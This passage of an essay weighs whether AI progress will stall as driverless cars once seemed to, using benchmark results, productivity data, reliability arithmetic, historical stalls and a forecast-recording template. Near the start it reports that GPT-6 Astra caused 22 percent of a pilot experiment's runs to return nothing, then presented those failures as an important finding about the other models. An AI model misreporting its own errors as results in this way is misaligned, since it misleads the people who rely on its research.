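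A careful person would have caught some of the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

The newer models have not solved the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent. The two were roughly level on the Capabilities Index, so the index did not show which would do Epoch AI's work better.

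Paying clients would also reject most of what the models produce. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the work is as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, later met it on 15.8 percent.

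Whole projects are harder to pass than single requirements. Suppose that a project has ten requirements, that it fails if any one of them fails, and that the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of an acceptable project |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real requirements differ in difficulty and are not independent. But they show how a model can improve a lot on the separate parts of a job before a client sees much benefit. Driverless cars face the same kind of reliability threshold, though there the failure is a crash rather than a rejected project.

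Most businesses have not seen much benefit from AI yet. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, near the low end of the range for annual growth over the previous two years. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms (Linford 2026, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*).

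These figures are poor evidence about what the models can do. Productivity would look much the same if the models had stopped improving, if they were improving but still not reliable enough, or if they were reliable but companies were slow to use them. Similarly, outsiders could not tell from seeing a safety driver in the seat why the driver was still there.

Epoch AI's own score may also understate progress because the test, like California's disengagement figures, leaves out work that a system has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

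### Reasons to expect AI to spread slowly too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting those products adopted. The speed of adoption depends on how quickly people and organizations change their habits, rules and equipment, which may take decades. Electric motors, for instance, did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

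Brooks makes a similar point about his own forecasts. He says that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and that many people mistake one for another. The companies and the press did this with driverless cars when they took a good demonstration as a sign that a service was imminent.

Models may also lack information that a person on the job would have. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives the example of a chatbot that always goes first in rock-paper-scissors and loses every round. Its guess that the human is good at reading robot minds overlooks the fact that the human sees its move before answering. Better models can presumably avoid this mistake, but an office also has many facts that nobody has told the model.

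Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis in 2023, concluded from them that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than it looked from test scores, and he expected this to hold throughout machine learning. A reader added that solving the main problem usually reveals smaller ones that also have to be solved before anyone can use the technology.

### Reasons to expect AI to spread faster

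Christiano also warned against generalizing too much from driving. He pointed out that driving, even for humans, depends far more than most jobs on constant attention and on avoiding mistakes in rare, dangerous moments. Software engineers can test their code and think before they act. In many jobs the exceptional moments are opportunities, and missing one does less harm than a crash.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *t* be the time a person would need to do a task alone, *c* the time needed to check the AI's version, *p* the chance that it needs repair, and *r* the time the repair takes. Using the AI saves time if

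c + p × r < t

Suppose a programming task takes eight hours without AI. If checking the AI's work takes one hour and repairing it always takes four, the total is five hours, so the AI is worth using even though it never gets the task completely right. A safety driver, however, has to watch the road for the whole trip, so *c* is as large as *t*, and supervised driving saves no labor however rarely the car makes a mistake. The company saves labor only when it removes the safety driver, which requires an extremely low failure rate.

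AI should therefore become useful gradually in work that is quick to check, and follow the pattern of driverless cars in work that takes almost as long to check as to do. Hong and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones that needed judgment. Even in coding, though, tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for, and GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment ran without crashing.

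Christiano also doubted that driving was an easy problem that AI should have solved first. Evolution has made humans excellent at seeing and reacting, so driving could be as hard for a machine as science or engineering. Progress in mathematics since 2024 supports this. A new model also reaches users as soon as a company releases it, whereas Waymo has to buy and equip every car. A model in a data center can be much larger than one that has to run on a car's computer.

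Expert opinion also differed between the two cases. In 2023 Christiano gave a 30 percent chance to AI that could do the work of human experts cheaply by July 2033, about what he thought he should have given his ten-city bets. People working on driverless cars had thought that figure too high for the bets, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought it too low for AI. With seven years left, some people already think AI is close to a limited version of this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that it still falls well behind people in important areas, and that for most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

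On balance, the driverless case applies best to jobs in which a hidden mistake has serious consequences and checking is slow, such as medical diagnosis, and poorly to mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check a good part of the work.

### Stalls that were real

This comparison rests on one technology, chosen because it recovered. People write about the pessimism over driverless cars because Waymo's taxis later appeared, and they have less reason to revisit technologies that everyone correctly gave up on. A reader could find one recovered case whether nine in ten stalled technologies recover or only one in ten, so this case is very weak evidence about the odds of recovery. The three AI stalls have the same weakness, and they are not independent of the driverless case, since cars and chatbots both benefited from progress in deep learning.

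Several stalls turned out to be real:

- **Expert systems.** These programs applied rules that human specialists had written down, and they were among the main hopes for AI in the 1980s. Nautilus's essay lists them among the fashions that the field later abandoned.
- **IBM's Watson in medicine.** IBM promoted it as a revolution in health care after it won a television quiz show in 2011. By 2022 the company was selling the health business off in parts.
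- **Supersonic airliners.** Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has done so since. The aircraft worked, but it was loud, thirsty and expensive. A technology can pass the capability check and still never spread.
- **Factoring large numbers with quantum computers.** Researchers factored the number 15, which has four binary digits, in 2001. Brooks reports that by late 2024 the record was 35 digits, while the smallest keys in commercial encryption have 1,024. He estimates that getting there could take another 500 years at that pace, and simple division gives more than 700. Better error correction could change this, which Brooks doubts will happen within ten years.

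Quantum factoring shows why a forecaster has to estimate both the remaining gap and the pace of progress. Its record has kept improving, so on the first check it would look like a slow ramp, but the gap is so large compared with the pace that it is hopeless on current trends.

The early history of neural networks is a less clear case. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks had severe limits, and interest cooled for more than a decade. But according to Nautilus's essay, their doubts about more complex networks were too pessimistic, and the networks that now run chatbots and driverless cars descend from the ones they studied.

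### What to record when the next stall is announced

Most of the pessimistic statements of 2019 and 2020 could not be scored because nobody wrote down what would prove them wrong. A reader can avoid this problem by writing that down in a short record on the day the news breaks. The table shows an example that somebody could have written in August 2025.

| What to write down | Example from August 2025 |
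|---|---|
| The claim, and the kind of task it concerns | GPT-5 is hardly better than earlier models in everyday use |
| A test, its version and its setup | ARC-AGI-2, standard setup: o3 scored 3% in May |
| An earlier score on a comparable test | FrontierMath: 2% before o3, 24% after it |
| The method said to be slowing | Pre-training; no such report about reinforcement learning |
| How long it takes to correct the model on a task from your own work | Two hours to fix a market summary that takes five to write |
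| Which outputs people now use without checking | Meeting notes, but not reports to clients |
| A forecast with a date and a probability | 70% that no model will score above 50% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026 |

The work examples and the forecast are invented. The forecast has already failed, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. The forecast's Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as always saying 50 percent. A forecaster who learns this can adjust the next forecast, but whoever wrote "further away than ever" had no way to do so.

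The row about your own work takes the most effort and is probably the most useful. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho proposes choosing real tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. AI failed all his tasks in February, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Anyone who copies the method should keep the instructions and grading the same and leave solved tasks on the list. Removing solved tasks can keep the average near 65 percent for years while models take over more and more of the job.
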